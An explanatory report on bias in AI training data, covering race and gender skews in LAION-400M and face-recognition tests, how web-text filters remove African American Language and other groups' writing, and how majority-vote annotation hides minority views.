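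For race, they used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They searched the captions for countries and other terms associated with each category and kept a picture only if all three models independently gave it the same label. The resulting classifier reached 87.4% on its test.

Two people also labelled 648 of the pictures. The researchers measured agreement on race with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The classifier's average agreement with the two people was 0.638, and their agreement with each other was 0.654. The classifier therefore did about as well as a person could, but the labels record how the people pictured look to others, and observers often disagree about that.

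About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The classifier labelled about 28% of the people White, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. Because it marked more than half of the boxes "unclear", White people were a clear majority of those it could classify.

To test for links with crime, Girrbach and colleagues collected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. They compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole collection:

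| Perceived group | Change in share when the caption contains a crime word |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People perceived as Middle Eastern were about three times as common among crime-related captions as elsewhere in the collection. These figures are relative, and White people still appear with crime words roughly twice as often as Black people do because the collection contains so many White people. News photographs with crime-related captions show victims, lawyers and police officers as well as criminals, and CLIP learns from all of these pairings of image and caption.

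The Middle Eastern figure needs extra caution. The race classifier was trained on pictures whose captions suggested a region and whose subjects three models classed as typical of it. This method favours distinctive pictures, as the search for "Bahamian" did, and one of the paper's examples shows a speaker in a white robe and headscarf. If the classifier recognises Middle Eastern people more readily in news photographs than in family snapshots, the measured link with crime will be too strong.

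A separate test of the captions' tone gave a similar result. Among captions that were not neutral, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest share of any racial group. The figures for men and women were 33% and 21%. In AI-written descriptions of the people, unusually common topics included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, basketball and assault or injury for Black men, and pregnancy and flowers for White women. It is still unknown whether models absorb the racial links in proportion, because the team's test was inconclusive for race.

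### Does more data dilute the skew?

A larger image collection might average out the faults of a smaller one if those faults were random noise. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on LAION-2B, an English-language collection about five times as large. The test photographs showed 597 people who had consented, been paid and chosen their own race and gender from a short list. All wore the same grey T-shirt and had a neutral expression.

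Each model had to match every face to one of eight captions. One was "a photo of a human being", and the others replaced "human being" with "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". The seven offensive labels came from OpenAI's test of CLIP, in which about 14% of Black faces received one of them. The study covered 14 models, but only three designs had versions trained on both collections. The table shows the share of men's faces that these three designs matched to "criminal" when trained on 400 million pairs and on 2 billion.

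| Model design | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, announced that larger training sets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals. This was true of the largest model, but both smaller models labelled men of every group "criminal" less often as the training set grew.

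Even in the larger model, the change for Black men was mostly from one insulting label to another. "Criminal" rose by about 63 percentage points, "suspicious person" fell by 65, and "human being" barely changed. Among women, "human being" fell by 15 points for Black women, 41 for Latina women and 56 for White women. The model trained on more data was therefore worse for these women, but this pattern doesn't fit the simple explanation that extra data mainly harms Black people.

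A larger collection can reduce the overall rate of an insulting label and still leave one group receiving it more often than another. In ViT-B-32, the extra data reduced the "criminal" label for both Black and White men, but much more for White men, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 46. The gap also grew in ViT-L-14, from 4 points to 16, but shrank slightly in ViT-B-16, from 26 to 23.

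Birhane and colleagues warn that different captions or models could easily reverse their results. The collections also differed in more than size. LAION's curators required a match score of at least 0.3 for the smaller collection but lowered this to 0.28 for the larger one, so the new pairs included looser matches. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) earlier reported that the average "criminal" score for Black men nearly tripled, from 0.22 to 0.65, but it used the same faces and collections, so it isn't independent confirmation.

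All these models almost never gave people labels that compare them to animals. *DataComp* (2023) trained models on another web collection, with the faces blurred, and found that they classed at most 0.1% of any group's faces as non-human. But subtler prejudices may grow with the size of the collection. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on larger collections judged people by their faces in ways closer to human biases.

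### Face collections and face recognition

Collections made for studying faces were skewed long before LAION. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of celebrities, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One system scored 97.35% on it, but its developers did not break the score down by race or gender. People building such collections often used face-detection software to find pictures, so any group the software missed would be missing from the collection too.

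In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used a six-point skin-type scale developed by dermatologists to examine two newer test collections. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, which a US government agency had designed to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of it. They then tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The portraits were well lit and the subjects faced the camera, so poor image quality is an unlikely explanation.

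The result is consistent with skewed training data but doesn't prove that it was the cause, because the test measured the companies' finished products and not their image collections. The test also involved guessing gender, which is a different task from recognising who someone is. In a sequel, *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found similar gaps in Amazon's software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

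IBM responded to criticism by assembling Diversity in Faces, a dataset of almost a million Flickr photographs chosen for variety in skin tone, age, gender and facial structure. Crawford and Paglen objected that it measured skull shapes, as nineteenth-century race science had done, and used people's pictures without their knowledge. Prabhu and Birhane report that the dataset was later deleted. Collecting more faces had addressed the lack of images of some groups but repeated ImageNet's problem with consent.

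Face recognition, which police use to find suspects, can miss a true match or match two different people. The second error, a false match, can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms for both errors. In its main study of demographic differences, NIST (2019) found that the gaps in error rates between groups varied widely by algorithm and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

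Companies that sell the technology stress that errors are rare. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for White men. One error in a thousand may be acceptable when a phone compares a face with its owner's. But if police compared a photograph with 10,000 strangers at these rates, they could expect about ten false matches for a Black woman and one for a White man. Developers can set a stricter threshold for such searches, but the algorithm will then miss more true matches.

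The technology has improved since then. Grother, who leads this work at NIST, presented results showing broad and lasting gains in one developer's algorithms from 2017 to 2026, and warned that continued use of old algorithms is a risk. But gaps between groups remain a concern, and NIST was still tracking them by age, sex and race in March 2025, when it updated the table on its *FRTE Demographics* page.

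In November 2026, Britain's police inspectorate reported that the algorithm police use to search stored images was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises coverage by the Guardian, some investigators also didn't know that a match is a lead, not evidence. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) cites a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women in research behind a London police trial of face recognition on phones. This is weaker evidence than a published test because CaraComp sells such software and reports the figure second-hand. Such error rates also depend heavily on the threshold and the size of the database.

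The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches by March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

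## Whose writing do the large text collections keep, and whose do they discard?

Common Crawl, the web archive behind LAION-400M, is also a main source of text for large language models. Much of it consists of menus, advertisements, spam and copied legal notices, so developers filter the pages automatically before training. They usually identify each page's language, remove duplicates, and filter for quality and toxicity, in varying order. Each step can remove one group's writing more often than another's.

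Very little text survives all the filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the filters behind DCLM-Baseline, an open English corpus, to a random sample of Common Crawl. They then counted the remaining tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

| Filter applied to the raw sample | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| English pages only | 28.2% |
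| Pages without much repetition | 45.3% |
| Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% |
| These three and similar rules together | 13% |
| All the rules, plus removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Removing duplicates and applying the classifier discards about five-sixths of the text that the simpler rules leave.

### Who is on the web to begin with?

A crawl can collect only what people have published on open websites. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen pages from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), an English collection made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Just over half were in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, 34 were hosted in India, one in the Philippines, and fewer than one each in Pakistan and Nigeria, although all four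 countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Websites often rent servers abroad, so some Nigerian pages will have counted as American. C4's filters may also account for part of the gap.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) located authors more directly, from what website owners write about themselves. The study used software to extract owners' interests, occupations and countries from the English "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, and most of those with a known location were American or British. An English web corpus therefore starts out with a lot of institutional writing from two countries.

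### Language identification and duplicates

A language identifier estimates the probability that a page is in a given language, and the developer sets the minimum probability for keeping the page. The minimum was 99% for English in C4, but it is 50% or 65% in some other corpora.

English-only corpora use a language filter to discard text in all other languages. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, this filter removed more than 70% of the tokens. That figure probably overstates how much writing was lost, because software designed mainly for English splits other languages into more tokens. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports how much of the training data for early language models was in languages other than English. The share was 4% for Meta's LLaMA, 7% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 22% for Google's PaLM and 71% for BLOOM, which was deliberately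 multilingual. Multilingual corpora can still lose or mislabel text, because language identifiers work much better for English than for other languages.

Lucy and colleagues found that language filters can also remove English pages from countries where English is not the main language, because the filters are designed for pages in a single language. An English page with Hindi captions, for instance, may get a low English score. Their study may understate this loss because it had already excluded pages with an English score of 50% or less.

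To remove duplicates, software compares pages or passages and keeps one copy of each, so that the model isn't trained on the same privacy policy thousands of times. Audits have focused on the other filters, so it is unclear whether this step discards more of some groups' writing than of others'.

### What counts as quality?

The simplest quality filters are rules about a page's length, repetition, symbols and common words. Lucy and colleagues tested the rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model. The rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from legal sites, and 38% of illustrators' pages but 16% of counsellors'. Shops and illustrators rely on pictures and product lists, so little ordinary prose remains once software has extracted the text. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

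Other quality filters are classifiers, which learn from examples of good writing that someone has to choose. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages from popular Reddit posts as good examples and random web pages as bad ones. The filter estimates the probability that a page belongs with the good examples. This score measures resemblance to those sources, because nobody had rated the pages individually. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition of quality as an example of how developers' values enter a system.

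In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. With other factors held constant, a school's average score was about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher.

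But these effects add up. Imagine one school in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000, and another in an entirely rural county, in an area where the figures are 15% and $100,000. By the study's formula, the urban school's articles would score about 13 points higher on average. Still, the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and subject matter could have a larger effect. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food.

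The scores bore little relation to other ideas of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score below amateur fan fiction.

Text with a high score can still be harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, built two such filters and compared them with tools that detect harmful language. Both filters were more likely to keep harmful sentences than other sentences. The filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of the harmful ones, and the one based on pages popular on Reddit removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the harmful ones.

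### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

Developers who want to remove toxic text therefore need a separate filter. C4's developers deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words, originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Long pages are more likely to contain a listed word. From the sizes Dodge and colleagues report, the list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the average deleted page was more than three times as long as the average remaining page.

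Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's variety of English with software trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places they were posted from. The list removed 42% of pages in African American Language (AAL), the varieties of English spoken in many Black American communities. It also removed 32% of pages in English typical of Hispanic users, but only 6.2% of those in English typical of White users. Part of the difficulty is that a word's meaning depends on who uses it. For example, the list includes a slur that many people find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it.

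Only 31% of a sample of deleted pages were mainly sexual, and others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read some of these and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of the pages they read were the kind the list was meant to catch, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

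Stranisci and Hardmeier tested how filters affect mentions of well-known people. The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Toxicity classifiers, which score whole sentences, removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, though usually more for women. The quality filters removed more mentions of men. The harm filters' higher removal rates for women partly reflect the filters' purpose, because the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

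In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, published an audit of four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are classifiers that block unsafe text while a model is in use. They took English sentences from 102,727 Common Crawl pages and identified those that mentioned a gender or a region of origin, directly or through the name of a known person. The C4 word list and all three guardrails flagged some groups much more often than others:

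| Sentences mentioning | C4 word list | Llama Guard (Meta) | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

For these groups, the other three filters showed small differences or the opposite pattern. One of them, a list of slurs, flagged 3.5% of sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of sentences about cisgender people. The paper's conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups is therefore too strong.

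The percentages also cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The 99.3% figure means that the word list flagged almost all of the flagged sentences about Central Americans, not that it would remove almost every sentence about them. A batch of sexual advertisements naming Central American countries could produce the same figure.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. For example, a toxicity classifier had flagged a description of how to examine a wart, and one student objected that removing it would deprive people of health information. With only two students and 500 sentences, this is weak evidence for how often filters make mistakes, and the students disagreed about 15% of the sentences. The sample also deliberately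 included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the students might have kept a smaller share of flagged text in a more typical sample.

The filters missed harmful text as well. Among 257,210 sentences that none of them had flagged, MD-Judge still classed 2,948 as toxic or demeaning.

### How much African American Language is left?

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora for AAL, using the same dialect software as Dodge and colleagues. AAL made up between 0.007% of documents, in RedPajama, and 0.18%, in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages and served as a baseline, the share was 0.0009%, or roughly one document in 110,000. The counts also support the earlier finding on C4, where the word list reduced the number of AAL documents by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604.

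These shares are far below what the US population would suggest, but they don't measure how many Black authors a corpus contains, because many AAL speakers publish in Standard American English (SAE), the variety taught in US schools.

The dialect software is also unreliable. Three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out from C4, looking for AAL features such as "he be driving", meaning that he usually drives. They found them in fewer than half of the texts at every level of the software's confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, so there may be even less AAL than the counts indicate.

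Much of the remaining AAL was unrepresentative of how its speakers talk. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but they differ from everyday conversation, and nothing in the training data labels them as lyrics. Among C4 texts with AAL features, the annotators judged 51% unlikely to be written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from company accounts imitating AAL to sell something.

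The annotators judged that 24.5% of the texts with AAL features reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a model to produce. The stereotype figure is especially uncertain, because the annotators agreed on it no more often than chance would predict. Both shares were higher before C4's developers applied the word list, so the list removed some harmful portrayals of AAL speakers along with a large part of their language.

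Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of AAL and SAE pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to keep the SAE pages. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, although Wikipedia is mostly in SAE.

This test used pages that the same dialect software rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, but in C4 the annotators had found AAL features in fewer than a third of such pages. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the low scores went to lists of keywords, which a quality filter should reject.

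A further test compared how the 16 filters treated AAL from conversations, tweets and song lyrics. Eleven were most likely to keep the conversations, which came from transcripts of recorded speech. But such transcripts are rare on the web, so a less strict filter would add few of them to a corpus. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

### What do developers gain by filtering?

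Developers have good reasons to filter. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 language models on different selections of data. Removing low-quality text improved results on question-answering tests, even though it left less data for training. Removing toxic text made models produce less of it but worsened their performance on other tasks.

Filtering for quality can conflict with reducing toxicity, since quality filtering also made models produce more toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier similarly found that harmful sentences often survive quality filters. Books illustrate why, since they had high-quality text but also the most toxic documents in the corpora that Longpre and colleagues examined.

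Filtering can help even in languages with less text available. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models trained several times on a small, high-quality selection did better than models trained once on a larger, less filtered one. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), accuracy rose by 6% between the lowest- and highest-quality data. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) also reports better results with filtered text, but the filter changed the mix of topics. It increased the share of Romanian text about food and dining, whereas a filter for English reduced that topic's share.

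Mohri and colleagues challenge the case for filtering, at least for very large training runs. They trained models of several sizes on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with at least 330 million adjustable numbers did best when trained long enough on the unfiltered sample. Larger models could even learn from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

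They estimate that an unfiltered collection of 240 trillion tokens could become the better choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They agree that filtering can help a great deal when less computing power is available. They measured how well the models predicted text, not how often the models produced toxic language.

The tests used to compare filters complicate both sides of this argument. Deas and colleagues point out that the benchmarks developers use to choose their data are unlikely to contain AAL, so a filter can remove nearly all AAL without lowering the model's score. Mohri and colleagues used test passages from a collection of educational pages, a set of AI-written texts and C4, so their results don't show how much AAL speakers would gain from an unfiltered corpus.

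### What do open corpora do now?

Recent open projects still follow much the same steps. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its developers drop non-English documents, apply a toxicity filter, and remove documents full of scanning errors, which they detect by looking for improbable words. In principle, this last filter could also catch dialect spellings such as "dat" and "gon", although it removes only documents with extremely low scores.

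*PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) extends this approach to Indian languages. Its developers sorted English and Indic documents into low, medium and high quality and kept only the high-quality ones. So even when a corpus adds a language, quality filtering still helps determine whose writing in that language it includes.

The word list from C4 is also still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers applied the list's German and English versions. They removed a text only when the proportion of listed words was too high, so one swear word no longer excludes a long article. The filter can still remove a short message in which a listed word is harmless.

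*DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) offers an alternative to permanently deleting text. It attaches quality scores and other labels to all 1.4 billion pairs of queries and documents in a dataset built for search models. The paper's own settings keep about 48% of the English pairs, but other users can choose different thresholds without repeating the whole process. RedPajama-v2 also comes with filter scores. Someone studying a dialect can therefore recover pages that the usual settings would exclude.

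Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that companies had become less open about filtering after a period of fuller disclosure. One example is the report on Google's Gemma models, which describes the filtering only in general terms.

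## What is lost when people and cultures are sorted into fixed categories?

To measure how much African American Language a filter removes, researchers first have to decide which texts count as African American Language, although many speakers mix it with Standard American English. Training a classifier requires the same kind of decision. Its developers draw up a list of categories, and for every example the model returns one probability per category, adding up to 100%. The label names one category as correct. The usual loss is

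loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the labelled category. Suppose a classifier has seven racial categories, and an annotator (a person who labels examples) has labelled a man with a Black mother and a Korean father "Black". The loss is zero only if the model is certain that he is Black. A model that answers "50% Black, 50% East Asian" has a loss of 0.69, so training pushes it away from the better description. If someone's group is missing from the list, the model can only divide its answer among groups to which that person doesn't belong.

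### Why no classification fits everyone

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe an ideal classification system as one that follows a consistent principle, has categories that don't overlap, and has a place for everything. No working system they examined met these requirements. The racial categories in collections of face images meet none of them. "Black" and "White" refer to race, "South Asian" to a region and "Latino" to an ethnicity whose members can be of any race. People with parents from two groups belong in both, and Indigenous Americans often have no category at all.

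Bowker and Star argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They consider this unavoidable and "not bad, but dangerous", and they don't conclude that people should stop classifying. People who fit the categories hardly notice them, but for others a classification can conflict with the life they actually lead. Bowker and Star call this twisting "torque".

Apartheid South Africa is an extreme example. A 1950 law assigned everyone to one of four main racial groups, which determined where they could live and work. Sandra Laing grew up with White parents, but when she was ten her school expelled her as "coloured", the official term for people of mixed race. She could then legally live with her family only as a registered servant. Two years later, after her parents had appealed, the authorities reclassified her as White. In 1983, a newspaper reported that she had applied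 to change her classification again so that she could live with a Black man.

Apartheid law required certainty about a person's race, but officials judged borderline cases by "appearance" and "general acceptance". In one test, they put a pencil in a person's hair and checked whether it fell out when the person bent down. David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, received a White identity card because his neighbours in Durban swore that they accepted him as White. Parliament then changed the law. Bowker and Star explain that apartheid mixed two kinds of category, one defined by a strict rule and the other by resemblance to a typical member. Those in power could use whichever suited them.

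Labels in a face dataset can involve the same mixture of criteria, though they don't decide where anyone may live. People from Northeast India are South Asian by geography, but an annotator who goes by looks may label some of them East Asian.

### Race depends partly on who is looking

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) assembled the 108,501 photographs in *FairFace* to correct for the heavy over-representation of White people in earlier face collections. They used seven groups, which Girrbach and colleagues later adopted for their audit of LAION-400M, with "South Asian" in place of "Indian". Such categories come partly from the US census and partly from how easily observers can tell groups apart. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that mixing race with ethnicity is inconsistent, but they did so to match earlier studies. A flawed scheme can survive because changing it would make new results hard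 to compare with old ones.

The same racial label may mean different things in different datasets. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, chose four datasets that sort people into Black, East Asian, South Asian and White. They trained a classifier on each and gave all the classifiers the same faces. The classifiers had learned noticeably different racial systems, and they agreed much less on some categories than on others. Among people an annotator had labelled White, they were most likely to agree about those with blond hair. A developer who removes an accuracy gap for "South Asian" faces in one dataset may therefore still find it in another. Even classifiers that agreed perfectly could all have learned the same stereotype.

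People disagree too. The two annotators in the LAION-400M study matched each other on race hardly better than the classifier matched them, with a kappa of 0.654 against 0.638. The formula for kappa helps to show what such a figure means:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.654 would mean that the annotators gave the same label to about 70% of the pictures, assuming they used the seven groups and "unclear" equally often, which makes chance agreement 12.5%. They often disagreed about whether a person was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about whether a person was East Asian or Southeast Asian. Other studies found even less agreement, Girrbach and colleagues add. Girrbach and colleagues selected their pictures by the classifier's labels, which probably made the task easier.

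Two annotators are too few to show why they disagreed. But Khan and Fu cite research in which observers' own racial identity affected how they classified others, and observers classified lighter-skinned people more consistently than darker-skinned people.

### Gender, emotion and skin tone

Observers agree much more about gender. When the annotators of LAION-400M compared their labels with the classifier's, they found nobody labelled male in one set and female in the other. Neither set had a label for non-binary people, since "mixed" meant that a box contained people of different genders. When most of a person was hidden, the classifier sometimes relied on clothing. High agreement thus shows that observers share conventions about how men and women look. If annotators mistake a transgender woman for a man, a model that makes the same mistake will count as accurate.

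Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna trace the European gender binary to sexology, physiognomy and phrenology in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and link it to colonial control (summarised in Foka and Griffin, *AI, Cultural Heritage and Bias*, 2024). People were divided into men and women long before these disciplines existed, so this history better explains why researchers came to treat a face as scientific evidence of gender than where the binary came from.

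Emotion labels usually come from the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman. In the 1960s and 1970s, he and his colleagues showed photographs of posed expressions to people in several countries, including remote communities in Papua New Guinea, and asked them to match each face with an emotion. They concluded that people everywhere recognise anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Many face collections use these six labels, often with "neutral" as a seventh. The list omits embarrassment, pride and mixed feelings, and a polite smile at a funeral is labelled "happiness". A short list can also make annotators appear to agree, because those who would have described a face in different words have to choose the same label.

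Skin-tone scales record a visible trait instead of assigning people to a race. The six-point scale used in *Gender Shades* comes from the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick, who wanted to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet light. His 1975 version covered only white skin. Two types for brown and black skin were added later, but the scale still made few distinctions among darker tones. In 2022, Google released a ten-shade scale by the sociologist Ellis Monk, meant to cover darker skin better.

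A skin-tone scale is suited to testing whether a camera or classifier works worse on dark skin. But lighting changes how skin looks in a photograph, and skin tone doesn't determine how others treat someone. Bowker and Star describe Jane-Anne Pepler, a White South African whose skin turned dark brown after surgery on her adrenal glands when she was fifteen. She was still legally White, but some of her school friends shunned her. Describing colour instead of race isn't automatically harmless, since a 1958 South African textbook on race included a scale for comparing skin colour.

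### How a majority vote erases a minority

Developers usually ask several annotators to label each example and store the most common answer. Suppose ten people judge whether a text is offensive. All three who belong to the group the text is about say yes, as does one of the other seven, while the remaining six say no. The vote is six to four, so the stored label is "not offensive", the same as if all ten had said no. A model trained on that label gets no information about the three group members' unanimous view.

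The three need at least three of the other seven to agree with them to reach a majority of six. The seven can reach six without any of the three. Hiring more annotators from the same population doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. Nor does it make disagreement disappear. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites research on whether one sentence follows from another, in which people continued to disagree as researchers collected more ratings. (The full reference is *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects.)

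*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting typically favours a Western, White and male perspective. Whether it does depends on who the annotators are. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations that records the raters' backgrounds. The largest groups of raters were White people, women, Generation Z and people with a degree.

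Oesterling and colleagues derived simple rules that matched each group of raters' judgements and compared them with rules learned from the overall majority vote. Most groups' rules picked out conversations that the group considered unsafe but the majority had marked as safe. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The researchers derived each group's rules from a majority vote within that group, so their method can still hide disagreement among, for example, Black raters.

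### What do models gain from disagreement?

The loss formula doesn't require a single correct answer. If two of three annotators choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", developers can train the model to give those labels probabilities of 67% and 33%. Other methods model each annotator separately or, as in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), group annotators by how often they agree. In jury learning, developers choose the make-up of a panel of simulated annotators and can see how different groups would probably judge the same text. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews more than 110 works on such methods and notes that they are also useful because a majority can outvote the only real experts.

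Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested three approaches on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about 48.7% of the posts used for training. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three annotators considered the post harmful but only some called it hate speech.

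| What the model learned from | Accuracy on undisputed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence in wrong answers at the hate/offensive boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of votes for each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Each annotator separately | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Keeping the annotators' disagreement made the models less confident when they were wrong, which would help a moderation service decide which posts to send to a person. It didn't make them more accurate on disputed posts, and Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that later training methods can't repair the labels. But their test counted the majority label as correct, so a model that sided with the outvoted annotator on every disputed post would have scored zero on those posts. The accuracy figures therefore can't show whether a model represents minority views well.

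Annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 73.1% of the pairs who disagreed about where hate speech begins, the highlighted words overlapped substantially, so the disagreements were not just carelessness. These annotators had noticed similar evidence but drawn the line in different places. However, HateXplain doesn't record who its annotators were, so the "minority" in the paper's title means whoever was outvoted, not necessarily a member of a minority group.

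Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the three labels with a graded scale of harm and asking members of the targeted communities to annotate. These annotators would have to read abuse about themselves, so the researchers call for fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental health support.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that a text counts as unsafe if any group considers it unsafe. This protects a group from harm that others overlook, but it can only make a system stricter. Word lists and safety classifiers already flag many harmless sentences about transgender people and women. These groups might lose more of their own writing if any single group's objection were enough to remove a text.

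### Labels inherited from museums and archives

Museums, libraries and archives have sorted people and cultures for centuries, and their catalogues now serve as training data. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (Gavali, Sebastian and colleagues, 2026) describes 62,519 records of photographs that the German Colonial Society and its successors collected between 1887 and 1943. Experts have tagged about 61% of the records with keywords from a special vocabulary. The plan is to train a model on the tagged pictures to suggest keywords for the rest, and experts will then review its suggestions.

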